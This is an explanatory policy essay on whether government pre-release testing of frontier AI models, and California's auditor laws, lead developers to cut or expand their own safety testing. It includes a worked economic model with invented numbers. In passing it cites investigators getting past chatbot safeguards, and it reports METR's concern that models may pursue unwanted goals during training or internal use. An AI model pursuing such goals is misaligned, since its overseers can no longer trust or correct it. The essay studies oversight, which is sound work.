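# Does government screening of AI developers' safety testing displace the developers' own testing?

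## What government screening is, and how displacement would show

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers before release. Their staff try to find out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, and how easily a user can get around its refusals. Since late 2023, governments have set up teams that run the same kind of tests. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in four weeks and learns that a government team will spend those weeks testing it for the same dangers. The developer's head of safety testing, who has a fixed staff, could drop the tests that the officials will run and put her people on something else. She could also add tests, because a flaw that the officials find first may delay the launch and embarrass the company. The White House is already asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30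 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* (2026).

Displacement means that government screening causes a developer to do less of its own testing, and reinforcement means that it causes the developer to do more. Economists call these effects crowding out and crowding in.

Government screening means a check of a developer's model or safety testing by a public body or a tester it accredits. The check takes place before release or as a condition of some benefit. Most screening concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Screening is certification when it ends in a pass, label or status that others may rely on. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) screens models but does not certify them. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that "the goal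 is not to designate any system as 'safe'", called its work a secondary check, and left release decisions to the companies. Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department unit long known as CAISI, tests under voluntary agreements. It had become CAISSI by the time PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about its independence from the White House.

A developer's own testing is the safety testing it plans and pays for, including work it commissions from contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned, separates first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by outsiders with no commercial tie to it. Own testing covers the first two. An external evaluator is any tester outside the developer, public or private, so a paid contractor's work fits both definitions. According to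 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and lets outside laboratories apply their own methods. If a developer stopped paying for such work because a government team now did it free, its testing budget would fall even if its employees worked the same hours.

### Four things a public body can screen

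Most outside scrutiny so far has examined the models themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. The British institute's methods include automated question sets, attempts by experts to break the safeguards, studies of how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than a web search does, and trials of models acting as semi-autonomous agents. Displacement is easiest to picture with this kind of testing, because the officials do the same job as the developer's own team.

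A public body can instead examine the developer's testing process. OpenAI describes a private example. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach a high level of biological or cyber capability. It did the expensive retraining itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results "rather than repeat similar work", because few organisations beyond the large laboratories have the equipment. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the assessors' comments, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it turned down the others. A developer cannot hand its testing over to this kind of reviewer, because there would then be nothing to review, but it can still shape the testing to suit the reviewer.

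The third possible object of screening is the developer as an organisation, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes release decisions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the organisation because a model can cause harm even if it is never released. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessors who have the same kind of access as employees to systems, staff and documents. Such an assessor could see whether the safety team had shrunk since the last visit, which a tester using an external interface could not.

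Finally, a government can screen the auditors who examine developers, rather than the developers themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that no developer picks its own auditor. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a rival design, in which developers choose among government-licensed private assessors called Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). In both designs, the developer's testers can reduce their effort, and so can the auditor's.

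### Where a fall in testing would appear

Staff hours alone are a poor measure of displacement, because developers are automating much of their testing and hours can fall while the number of tests grows. Outsiders also seldom see the hours. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on outside assessments as sparse and inconsistent, with details of method often missing.

Calendar time may be a more useful sign of displacement. Brundage and colleagues describe commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A manager who wants to cut two weeks from internal testing can make a stronger case if a government team is also testing the model. The government's testing period could even lengthen the total time before release while the developer's share of it shrinks.

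Displacement could also show in the range of dangers that a developer tests for. The British institute's first agenda covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards, and the institute acknowledged that there were other risks outside it. A developer might drop the topics that officials cover to avoid duplication, or drop the others because it thinks only the official topics now count. A count of topics would show the same fall in both cases, though the second is far more dangerous.

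A developer's own tests can become copies of the official ones even if it spends as many hours and weeks on testing as before and covers the same topics. A developer that practises for a known test learns whether its model will pass, but little about flaws the examiners have not thought of. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential for a related reason, to prevent manipulation. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objects to secrecy in the American process because nobody outside it can judge whether the evaluators are competent or their criteria sound. He accepts that some details should stay secret, but would publish the criteria.

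Government screening can also lead rivals, customers and independent researchers to do less checking of their own. This falls outside the definition of displacement, but it affects the developer's incentives because these groups might expose a careless test. Brundage and colleagues see a benefit of auditing in letting companies and agencies rely on a shared assessment instead of evaluating frontier systems themselves. That avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means fewer people check the systems. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* warns purchasers who took comfort from official testing that they must still do their own due diligence, since the institute's remit is narrow and buyers remain responsible for how a deployed service behaves.

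### Effort and safety

The risk to the public is the escape probability, the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw that gets past both the developer's own testing and the government screen. This risk does not necessarily rise when a developer tests less.

Displacement can leave the public safer or less safe than it was before screening, depending on which tests the developer cuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 possible flaws, all equally serious and equally likely, and that the developer's tests would find 80 of them, so 20 escape. Government tests would find 30, including 24 that the developer would also find. If the developer changes nothing, the two together find 86 flaws and 14 escape. Now suppose the developer saves money by cutting the tests that found ten of its 80. If the government tests find all ten of those flaws, 14 still escape, and the public is safer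 than before screening even though displacement has occurred. If the government tests find none of the ten, 24 escape, and the public is less safe than with no screening.

So the overlap between the two sets of tests matters as much as the amount of testing. Governments may be able to find things that developers cannot. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, likewise considers outside assessment especially helpful in classified or highly specialised areas where a developer may lack the data or expertise. It may be sensible for a developer to leave part of the weapons testing to people with security clearances, but it takes a risk if it assumes that they have checked everything else too.

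Some dangers arise before a model is released, so more release testing would not prevent them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that itself evaluates frontier models, lists three: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue unwanted goals during training or internal use. METR thinks release testing is probably necessary and does not want developers to stop it, but it wants more emphasis on earlier testing, security and internal monitoring. A developer that moved staff from release testing to protecting its model weights would record a fall in testing but might well be safer as a result.

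### The missing comparison

Even perfect records of a developer's testing before and after screening began would not show what the screening caused, because screening tends to arrive when danger and attention are both rising. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find security flaws in software, partly motivated the presidential order on voluntary government testing. The Next Web also traces the widening of the American testing agreements in May 2026 to Mythos. A model with such abilities gives its developer reason to test harder with or without government screening. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes developers investing in internal evaluation because models now carry out tasks in many steps and use outside tools, so a single question no longer reveals the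 risk. Bad publicity also puts pressure on both governments and developers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that after investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms, a senator called for legislation and the companies described their work to strengthen those safeguards.

A rise in a developer's own testing after screening starts is therefore weak evidence that screening reinforces that testing, and it can conceal displacement. If a developer would have doubled its testing without screening because its models became more capable, but increased it by only half, a quarter of the testing it would have done is missing.

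It is just as easy to mistake an unrelated change to a developer's safety teams for displacement. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions. They attribute such changes to shifting corporate priorities and commercial pressure. If one of these changes had come a month after a government testing agreement, it would have looked like displacement.

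The usual way to detect displacement is to compare developers under screening with similar developers outside it, but hardly any frontier developers are outside it. By The Next Web's count, the five companies with American testing agreements account for the vast majority of frontier development. Comparing screened models with unscreened ones is also unreliable, because the British institute selects models partly by their estimated risk, and developers would test the riskiest models most closely anyway. It would be better to check whether, within a single company, testing for cyber misuse, which officials check, grew more slowly than testing for a danger they don't check. Even this comparison could mislead, because officials may choose to check the dangers that are growing fastest.

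### Two expectations

Because there is so little direct measurement, people in the AI debate argue mostly from incentives and from other industries. One camp expects official vetting to give false assurance. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl opposes the plan for licensed IVOs, which would give developers that opt in partial protection from liability. He expects auditors to offer the minimum that the government defines and to compete for developers' business on speed and price, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. Others distrust direct government testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that Britain's voluntary approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight,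 and Londoño argues that a secret test cannot reassure anybody.

None of these four predicts that developers will cut their own tests, and the prediction does not follow from what they say. A worthless pass gives a developer no reason to test less unless it brings something that careful testing used to bring, such as customers' trust or a defence in court. Londoño comes closest when he asks whether a laboratory that made a false safety claim, but received government approval anyway, would still be liable for the damage. A law that reduced the damages it owed would be a liability shield, and would weaken one of the main reasons to test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe another way testing could decline, in which organisations optimise for the regulatory minimum and do no more than it requires. They still favour certification, provided that it is independent and rewards results beyond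 the minimum.

Others expect outside review to strengthen developers' internal work. Brundage and colleagues write that anticipating it "may encourage investing in more robust mitigations earlier in development", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also expects third-party assessment to create incentives for safer models. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found problems which developers then fixed before release. These fixes are good evidence that screening can catch what a developer missed, but they do not show that anyone tested more beforehand.

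Developers and official testers mostly say that the two kinds of testing complement each other. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a layer alongside its internal work that protects against self-confirmation, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents such assessment as additional evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments do not replace internal processes. UK AISI says that independent evaluations complement the developers' own, and has called the companies "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". These parties have an interest in the arrangement and are describing how it ought to work. A company that planned to rely on the government's tests would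 probably not say so.

The two camps may be right about different parts of the same company. The head of testing with four weeks left could prepare more thoroughly for the cyber tests she knows officials will run by moving staff away from testing for a danger that nobody outside the company will check.

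## The screening schemes for AI developers in late 2026

A head of testing planning around a government check needs to know who will do the testing, who will pay for it, whether the company may decline, and what happens if the model does badly. Her company gains much more from relying on a check that is free and brings some legal protection than from relying on one that officials may never carry out.

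None of the US federal testing schemes of 2026 lets officials hold back a model that does badly. California has passed statutes that bind only auditors, and developers don't have to hire one. The table compares the main schemes and includes a set of Californian proposals that are not yet law.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who pays | Compulsory for developers? | Can a fail stop release? | What a pass earns |
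|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | Government staff | Government; no fee announced | No | No | No formal benefit |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Government, using a classified cyber test | Government, if funds are available | No | No | The order creates no pass |
| White House accord (US) | Company teams, then an outside auditor | Not specified | No | No legal power to stop it | No formal benefit |
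| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Private auditors, registered or state-designated | Developer may pay, at market rates | No | No | A completed audit is "relevant" in a lawsuit |
| Proposals of November 2026 (California) | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | Developer, perhaps with a surcharge | Yes | State could order an emergency shutdown | Not specified |
| UK AISI | Government staff | Government | No | No | No formal benefit |
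| Code of practice (EU) | Outside evaluators whom the developer finds | Developer has to arrange it | For signatories, with exceptions | Not automatically | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Certifying bodies with state support | Applicant, with possible aid for small firms | No | No | Priority in public purchasing |

### Federal testing by agreement

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after public release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI and the companies had renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including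 some of unreleased advanced models.

The announcement mentions no fee, no penalty for a bad result and no certificate for a good one. A developer therefore gets skilled testing free, and could cut its own costly weapons and cyber tests and rely on the officials' tests instead. This makes these agreements the most obvious place to look for displacement in the American system. But the developer gets no formal pass to show a customer or a judge, so it still has its usual reasons to worry about what the officials missed.

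How safely a developer could cut its own testing depends on which version of the model the officials see. NIST explains that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Such a test shows what the model could do for an attacker who had got past its refusals, but not how hard it is to get past them. A developer that cut back its safeguards testing because CAISI had examined the model might therefore leave some safeguards untested.

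The agreements also cover testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts, gives regular feedback. A company would struggle to reproduce this part of the work, so the official tests may overlap less with its own than their subject headings would indicate. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the information-sharing, but the developer decides whether to make them.

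### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up another voluntary arrangement, which covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. Much of the order concerns defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities, and the model testing serves that aim.

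The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and become a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model under development would be covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would receive it before others.

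This benchmark measures how good a model is at attacking computers. A low score means only that the model fell short of the threshold on that measure, so it is not a pass in the ordinary sense. The score does not show whether the developer's safeguards work or whether its staff tested the model well. A company could reasonably use the result to check its own estimate of the model's hacking ability, if officials share it. The order leaves that decision to the agencies, telling them to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

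Secrecy makes the classified test harder to game, but the company can't tell which of its own tests the government has duplicated. A careful manager would keep them all, but one looking for savings could assume that the classified test covered whatever she wanted to cut, and colleagues without clearance would find it hard to prove her wrong.

The order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Press accounts usually describe this period as 30 days before release, but the public may have to wait longer than the partners. Suppose a company gives a model to the government on 1 March, to a group of banks and hospitals on 31 March and to everyone else in May. The company's own testers could keep working through April, so the government's testing need not leave them less time. But the model may change during April,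 and the order does not give officials another look at it.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also makes all the work subject to available appropriations and contains no protection for a developer sued over harm. So a company that takes part gets no permission to release, which it did not need, and no defence in court.

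Officials met the order's deadline, but outsiders know little about what they produced. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that on 3 August the White House announced a finished framework without disclosing the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the tests as voluntary assessments of offensive cyber capability and reported that talks on next steps had begun. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

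Without the missing document, the most important unknown is what officials would do after a bad result. They might only tell the company, or they might ask it to delay, restrict access, or repair the model and resubmit it. The order prevents them from turning any of these into a licence, but a White House request can influence a company even without legal force. A developer that expects such a request has much more reason to look for problems before officials do than one that expects only a private conversation.

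### Deadlines that let a model ship

Executive Order 14409 limits how long the government has with a model but does not make release depend on a finding. If the evaluators need six weeks and have four, the developer can release the model before they finish testing it. The American AI Security Act, a federal bill, uses a more formal deadline. The government would review the model within a fixed period, after which the developer may deploy it.

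Such a deadline protects a company from indefinite delay by the agency. It also makes safety depend partly on the agency's staffing. If three developers submit models in one month and the agency has enough people to examine only two properly, it can either skip the third or examine all three badly. The deadline passes for all three either way, and a customer who knows only that a model went through the review period cannot tell whether the agency finished examining it.

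A developer may know better than its customers how thorough a review will be. If it expects a thin review and fears the consequences of an accident, it has good reason to keep testing, since nobody else will have caught the flaw. If it mainly wants to tell customers that its model has been reviewed, a thin review serves it as well as a thorough one. A deadline therefore weakens one pressure to prepare, because the developer can reach its launch date without convincing the officials, but it doesn't settle whether screening displaces testing.

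Requiring developers to wait for the agency's decision before release would restore that pressure. Each unanswered question could add days to the wait, and well-documented internal tests might shorten it. But safe models would be delayed too, and an agency with only two good testers would hold up the whole industry. The federal schemes of 2026 avoid these delays by leaving the release decision to the company.

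### An outside auditor without a government examiner

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to arrange their own scrutiny. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies first monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

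If the companies keep to the accord, some of them will have to do more internal checking than before, because the first two layers consist of internal checks. The external auditor is a weaker substitute for those checks than a government tester would be. It assesses whether the company's controls are working, and a company that had dismantled them would have little to show it.

A developer might still reduce its controls to those the auditor asks about. It would have some freedom to do so because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so they will have a large part in deciding what counts as a good audit of themselves.

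The accord creates no new legal requirement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It is not government screening as defined here, because no public body tests the models or accredits the auditor, though the president's signature may lead customers to treat it similarly. Spending on the auditor also makes displacement harder to measure. If a developer cuts its internal team by ten people and spends the same money on an outside firm, its testing budget has not fallen, but the people who know the model best have less time to examine it.

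### California regulates the auditors

California has written the most detailed rules for private examiners. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state give some of them the higher status of IVO. Both concern a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

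From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay annual fees, disclose information about themselves and meet standards of independence. The state can investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. But SB 813 expressly allows developers to build and sell AI in the state without an audit or an IVO.

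Auditing a developer's internal controls affects which tests it has reason to run. California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq lists what a covered audit report must contain, including whether the company kept to its internal safety standards, what deficiencies the auditor found and how the company is to remedy them. A developer that runs all five of the tests it promised has no deficiency to explain, but one that runs nineteen of twenty does, even though it has tested far more. An auditor could object that five tests are too few, but checking compliance alone will not reveal that problem.

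IVOs may look further than this. To be designated, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the scheme, must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know where models fail, so their advice could make the tests more realistic. It could also make the tests less demanding, since their employers will have to meet the standards.

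SB 813 lets the company being assessed pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The ban doesn't stop a developer that dislikes a harsh assessment from hiring another firm the following year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

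The legislature also loosened AB 1405's limits on auditors' employment. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters, the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier laboratory can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends, which gives the auditor a reason to please the laboratory during the audit.

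### What a California audit is worth in court

The first version of SB 813, which is available with the later drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered AI developers protection from liability. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The presumption applied only if the model was certified at the time of the harm, and the certifier could withdraw its certificate. A developer that lowered its standards after certification would therefore have risked losing a valuable protection.

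Lawmakers removed both the certificate and the presumption. Section 8898.4 of the enacted law instead provides that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". According to the Mondaq briefing, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The briefing advises developers to make a documented decision about whether to be audited.

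The clause makes it relevant that an audit took place, even if the developer did badly in it. A company could cite even a critical report as a sign of care, and the injured person's lawyer could then ask what the company did about the criticisms. If the report lists an unrepaired flaw, it may be the best evidence in the case that the developer knew of the flaw.

This gives a developer reason to test before the audit and fix the worst defects before they appear in a report. It also gives a less scrupulous developer reason to buy a narrow audit, or none. The statute slightly discourages this, because an audit counts only if it follows a standard identified under the law, and AB 1405 requires the report to describe the audit's limitations. No case has yet shown how far a judge would discount a narrow audit. The clause as enacted is much weaker than the presumption it replaced, so arguments about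 how a strong shield affects testing do not apply directly to the law California passed.

Another provision, which affects cost more than liability, requires the agency to try to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits that companies have already obtained for substantially similar purposes, if those audits meet the law's requirements. Mondaq's examples are audits under NIST's framework for managing AI risk and under ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management. A company that already does this work may need to add very little. That is sensible if the earlier audit covered the same dangers, but it also means that companies can join the new scheme without doing any new testing.

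### California's next step

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, rather than by the statutory deadline of 1 January 2028, and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also called for advice on whether the law should place auditors inside frontier laboratories, require outside verification of safety filings, and require a way to shut models down in an emergency.

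The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would replace much of the voluntary system. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would no longer benefit from promising little, because they could not choose the standard auditors judged them by. Testing during training would also cover dangers that arise inside the company before release.

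The panel wants the state to license IVOs and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill. It also asks the state to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer hire their own auditors. Assignment would address the problem Saurous described better than a ban on result-based fees, because an auditor would not need to please one company to get work from the next. But a developer could still cut its own tests because it expects a competent auditor to repeat them soon, and if anything, that expectation becomes more reasonable as auditors improve.

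A surcharge on audit fees could unintentionally discourage AI companies from ordering voluntary audits. CalMatters reports that the panel suggests such a surcharge, with the money going to CalCompute, a public computing project. If it applied to both compulsory and voluntary audits, a company covered by the scheme could reduce what it pays by skipping the voluntary ones. The effect might be small if the rate were low.

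The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This emergency power would not include a right to block a release after a failed test. Developers would still benefit from avoiding such an emergency, and the panel also recommends that they show in advance that they can turn their models off. The panel's proposals are still advice, but legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

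Other states have chosen approaches between these two Californian models. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of developers from 2028, while Connecticut is piloting IVOs. Yearly audits are poorly suited to frontier development because a company may release several models between audits. Their effect on testing will depend on whether the auditor reviews all of those releases or only the company's current procedures.

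### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

Britain separates official testing from private assurance. UK AISI tests frontier models at public expense and says it does not certify them. Like the American agreements, this gives developers free expertise but no official approval. A company could still save as much money by leaving tests to the institute as it could if the institute certified models.

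The British government published a *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* in 2025, which aims to build a profession of private AI auditors. It begins with a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, and it supports the market with an innovation fund. The roadmap favours certifying auditors over certifying the AI systems they assess. It does not require developers to hire auditors, so demand will have to come from customers, insurers and companies that want the reassurance.

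The European Union asks for outside evaluation in addition to the developer's own. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a way to show compliance. Companies that do not sign the code must satisfy the Act by other means. Signatories commit to internal evaluations and, for each serious risk, to evaluations by qualified independent outsiders as well. On its face, this forbids companies from simply replacing internal evaluations with outside ones, but the code cannot as easily control how much effort they put into the internal work.

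The duty to use an external evaluator has two exceptions. The first applies if a signatory can show that its model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This requires good evidence about its own model, so the exception may encourage internal testing. The second applies if the signatory has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is easier to abuse, since a low fee or poor access to the model can deter good candidates, but it is hard to do without while qualified evaluators are scarce.

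A poor external result does not automatically stop a release under the code. But the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, so bad findings may have legal consequences later. That is a stronger threat than anything in the American agreements, and the developer faces it whether the outside tester found the flaw or both of them missed it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on rewards. The government may support bodies that offer voluntary verification and certification of AI systems, and may help small firms get certified. Companies must try to get certified before they offer AI for sensitive uses, and public agencies must give priority to certified products when they buy for such uses. Certification therefore has commercial value, though the law does not make it a condition of sale. China controls market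 entry more tightly, requiring public-facing AI services to complete a filing before launch.

### From the text to the testing

The most elaborate of these schemes are too new to have a track record. California has yet to publish its criteria for IVOs, so no developer can have commissioned an audit from one, and no court has decided what makes an audit "relevant". SB 813 will require IVOs to summarise their methods and disclose changes in their funding and governance in annual reports to the legislature, but these reports need not cover whether developers' own testing teams have grown or shrunk.

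Even when a rule is settled, two companies can respond to it in opposite ways. Lawyers at one may read section 8898.4 and recommend three more weeks of internal testing to keep embarrassing defects out of the auditor's report. Lawyers at the other may recommend a cheap audit and a smaller testing team because they think a judge will give some credit for any audit. Both companies would be complying with the statute, and only their staffing plans and test records would show the difference.

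## Formal models of when a public test replaces a firm's own

The two sets of lawyers reading section 8898.4 would give different advice because one fears what an auditor's report would do to the company and the other does not. Economists have modeled this sort of choice for electronics, medical devices, dangerous activities in general and, more recently, AI. None of these models measures what any AI developer does, but they help identify which facts would settle whether government screening displaces developers' own testing, and those are not always the facts people argue about.

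### The price of a missed flaw

The following model is an illustration devised for this reference, with invented numbers. A new AI model has a dangerous flaw with probability p. If the flaw exists, the developer's own testing finds it with probability d, which the developer chooses. The developer repairs any flaw it finds. Testing costs cd²/2, so each equal increase in d costs more than the last, and a developer with a lower c finds flaws more cheaply.

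Government testers then examine the model and catch a flaw that the developer missed with probability s. A catch costs the developer K, which covers the delay, the rushed repair and the embarrassment. A flaw that gets past both costs the developer L in lawsuits, lost customers and whatever else follows an accident. A missed flaw therefore costs sK + (1 − s)L on average, and the developer's total expected cost is

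cd²/2 + p(1 − d)[sK + (1 − s)L].

This cost is lowest where the price of a little more testing equals the loss that the extra testing avoids, which gives

d = p[sK + (1 − s)L]/c.

With no screen, s is zero and d = pL/c. The screen therefore changes d by ps(K − L)/c, which is negative exactly when K is smaller than L. Screening thus displaces the developer's own testing when the developer loses less from a catch by officials than from an accident. Each catch replaces a loss of L with a loss of K, so when K is smaller, the developer expects to lose less from a missed flaw and spends less on avoiding one.

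The table sets p at 0.2 and L at 100, in millions of dollars. The escape probability is p(1 − d)(1 − s).

| Developer | Screen | Own testing (d) | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (c = 40) | None | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Ordinary (c = 40) | s = 0.5, K = 20 | 0.30 | 0.070 |
| Ordinary (c = 40) | s = 0.5, K = 120 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Diligent (c = 25) | None | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Diligent (c = 25) | s = 0.1, K = 20 | 0.736 | 0.0475 |
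| Diligent (c = 25) | s = 0.9, K = 20 | 0.224 | 0.0155 |

When K is 20, the screen reduces the ordinary developer's chance of finding a flaw by two-fifths, but the public is still safer than without a screen because the screen catches half of the flaws the developer misses. When K is 120, the developer tests more than it would without a screen, and the risk to the public falls further.

K exceeds L only if the company would rather have the accident than the official finding. This can happen because a finding that stops a launch costs money at once, while the victims of an accident may never trace it to the company. The American testing agreements carry no penalty and give the government no power to delay a release, so K is probably small under them. If so, the model implies that the agreements displace some of the developers' own testing, though a small s would keep the effect small.

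The diligent developer already finds four flaws in five, so a weak screen catches few additional flaws and can discourage a lot of good testing. A very weak screen raises the escape probability whenever p(2L − K) is greater than c. With K at 20, p(2L − K) is 36, while c is 25 for the diligent developer and 40 for the ordinary one. A very weak screen therefore raises the risk from the diligent developer and lowers it from the ordinary one. For the diligent developer, the escape probability peaks at about 0.055 when officials catch roughly a third of the missed flaws, and it does not drop below its original 0.040 until they catch about 69 per cent. The developer has no reason to object, because the weakest screen in the table lowers its expected costs from $12 million to about $11.6 million.

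These results assume that the developer knows how good the officials are. Suppose the diligent developer believes that the screen catches 90 per cent of missed flaws when it really catches 10 per cent. It cuts d to 0.224, as in the last row, and the escape probability rises to about 0.14, more than three times the risk with no screen. Developers can more easily make this mistake when the government keeps its methods secret, as the White House has done with its framework. A developer that underrates the officials will instead test more than it would if it knew the truth.

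The model treats testing as one quantity, although a developer can cut cyber tests and add biological ones. It also assumes that L is the same whether or not the developer took part in the screening, which would not hold if taking part brought a liability shield.

### When both sides run the same tests

The formula assumes that the screen is as likely to catch a flaw the developer missed as any other flaw. But if officials use the developer's methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both sides find the easier flaws first, that officials can find the easier half, and that the ordinary developer finds the same half when there is no screen. If the developer does not change its testing once the screen is introduced, the officials catch nothing new and the escape probability stays at 0.10.

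But if K is 20, the developer will cut its own testing from 0.50 to 0.10. Officials would catch every flaw in the easier half anyway, so the developer minimises its costs by finding the easiest tenth itself and leaving them the rest. The escape probability is still 0.10, so taxpayers pay for tests the developer used to run and get no extra safety. If officials could find only the easiest 40 per cent, the developer would still cut its testing to 0.10, and the escape probability would rise to 0.12.

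A high K doesn't fix this arrangement. When K is 120, the developer still finds the easier half of the flaws, because it now has a strong incentive to find them before the officials do. But it has no new reason to look for the harder half, because the officials can't find those, so the reinforcement in the table's third row disappears.

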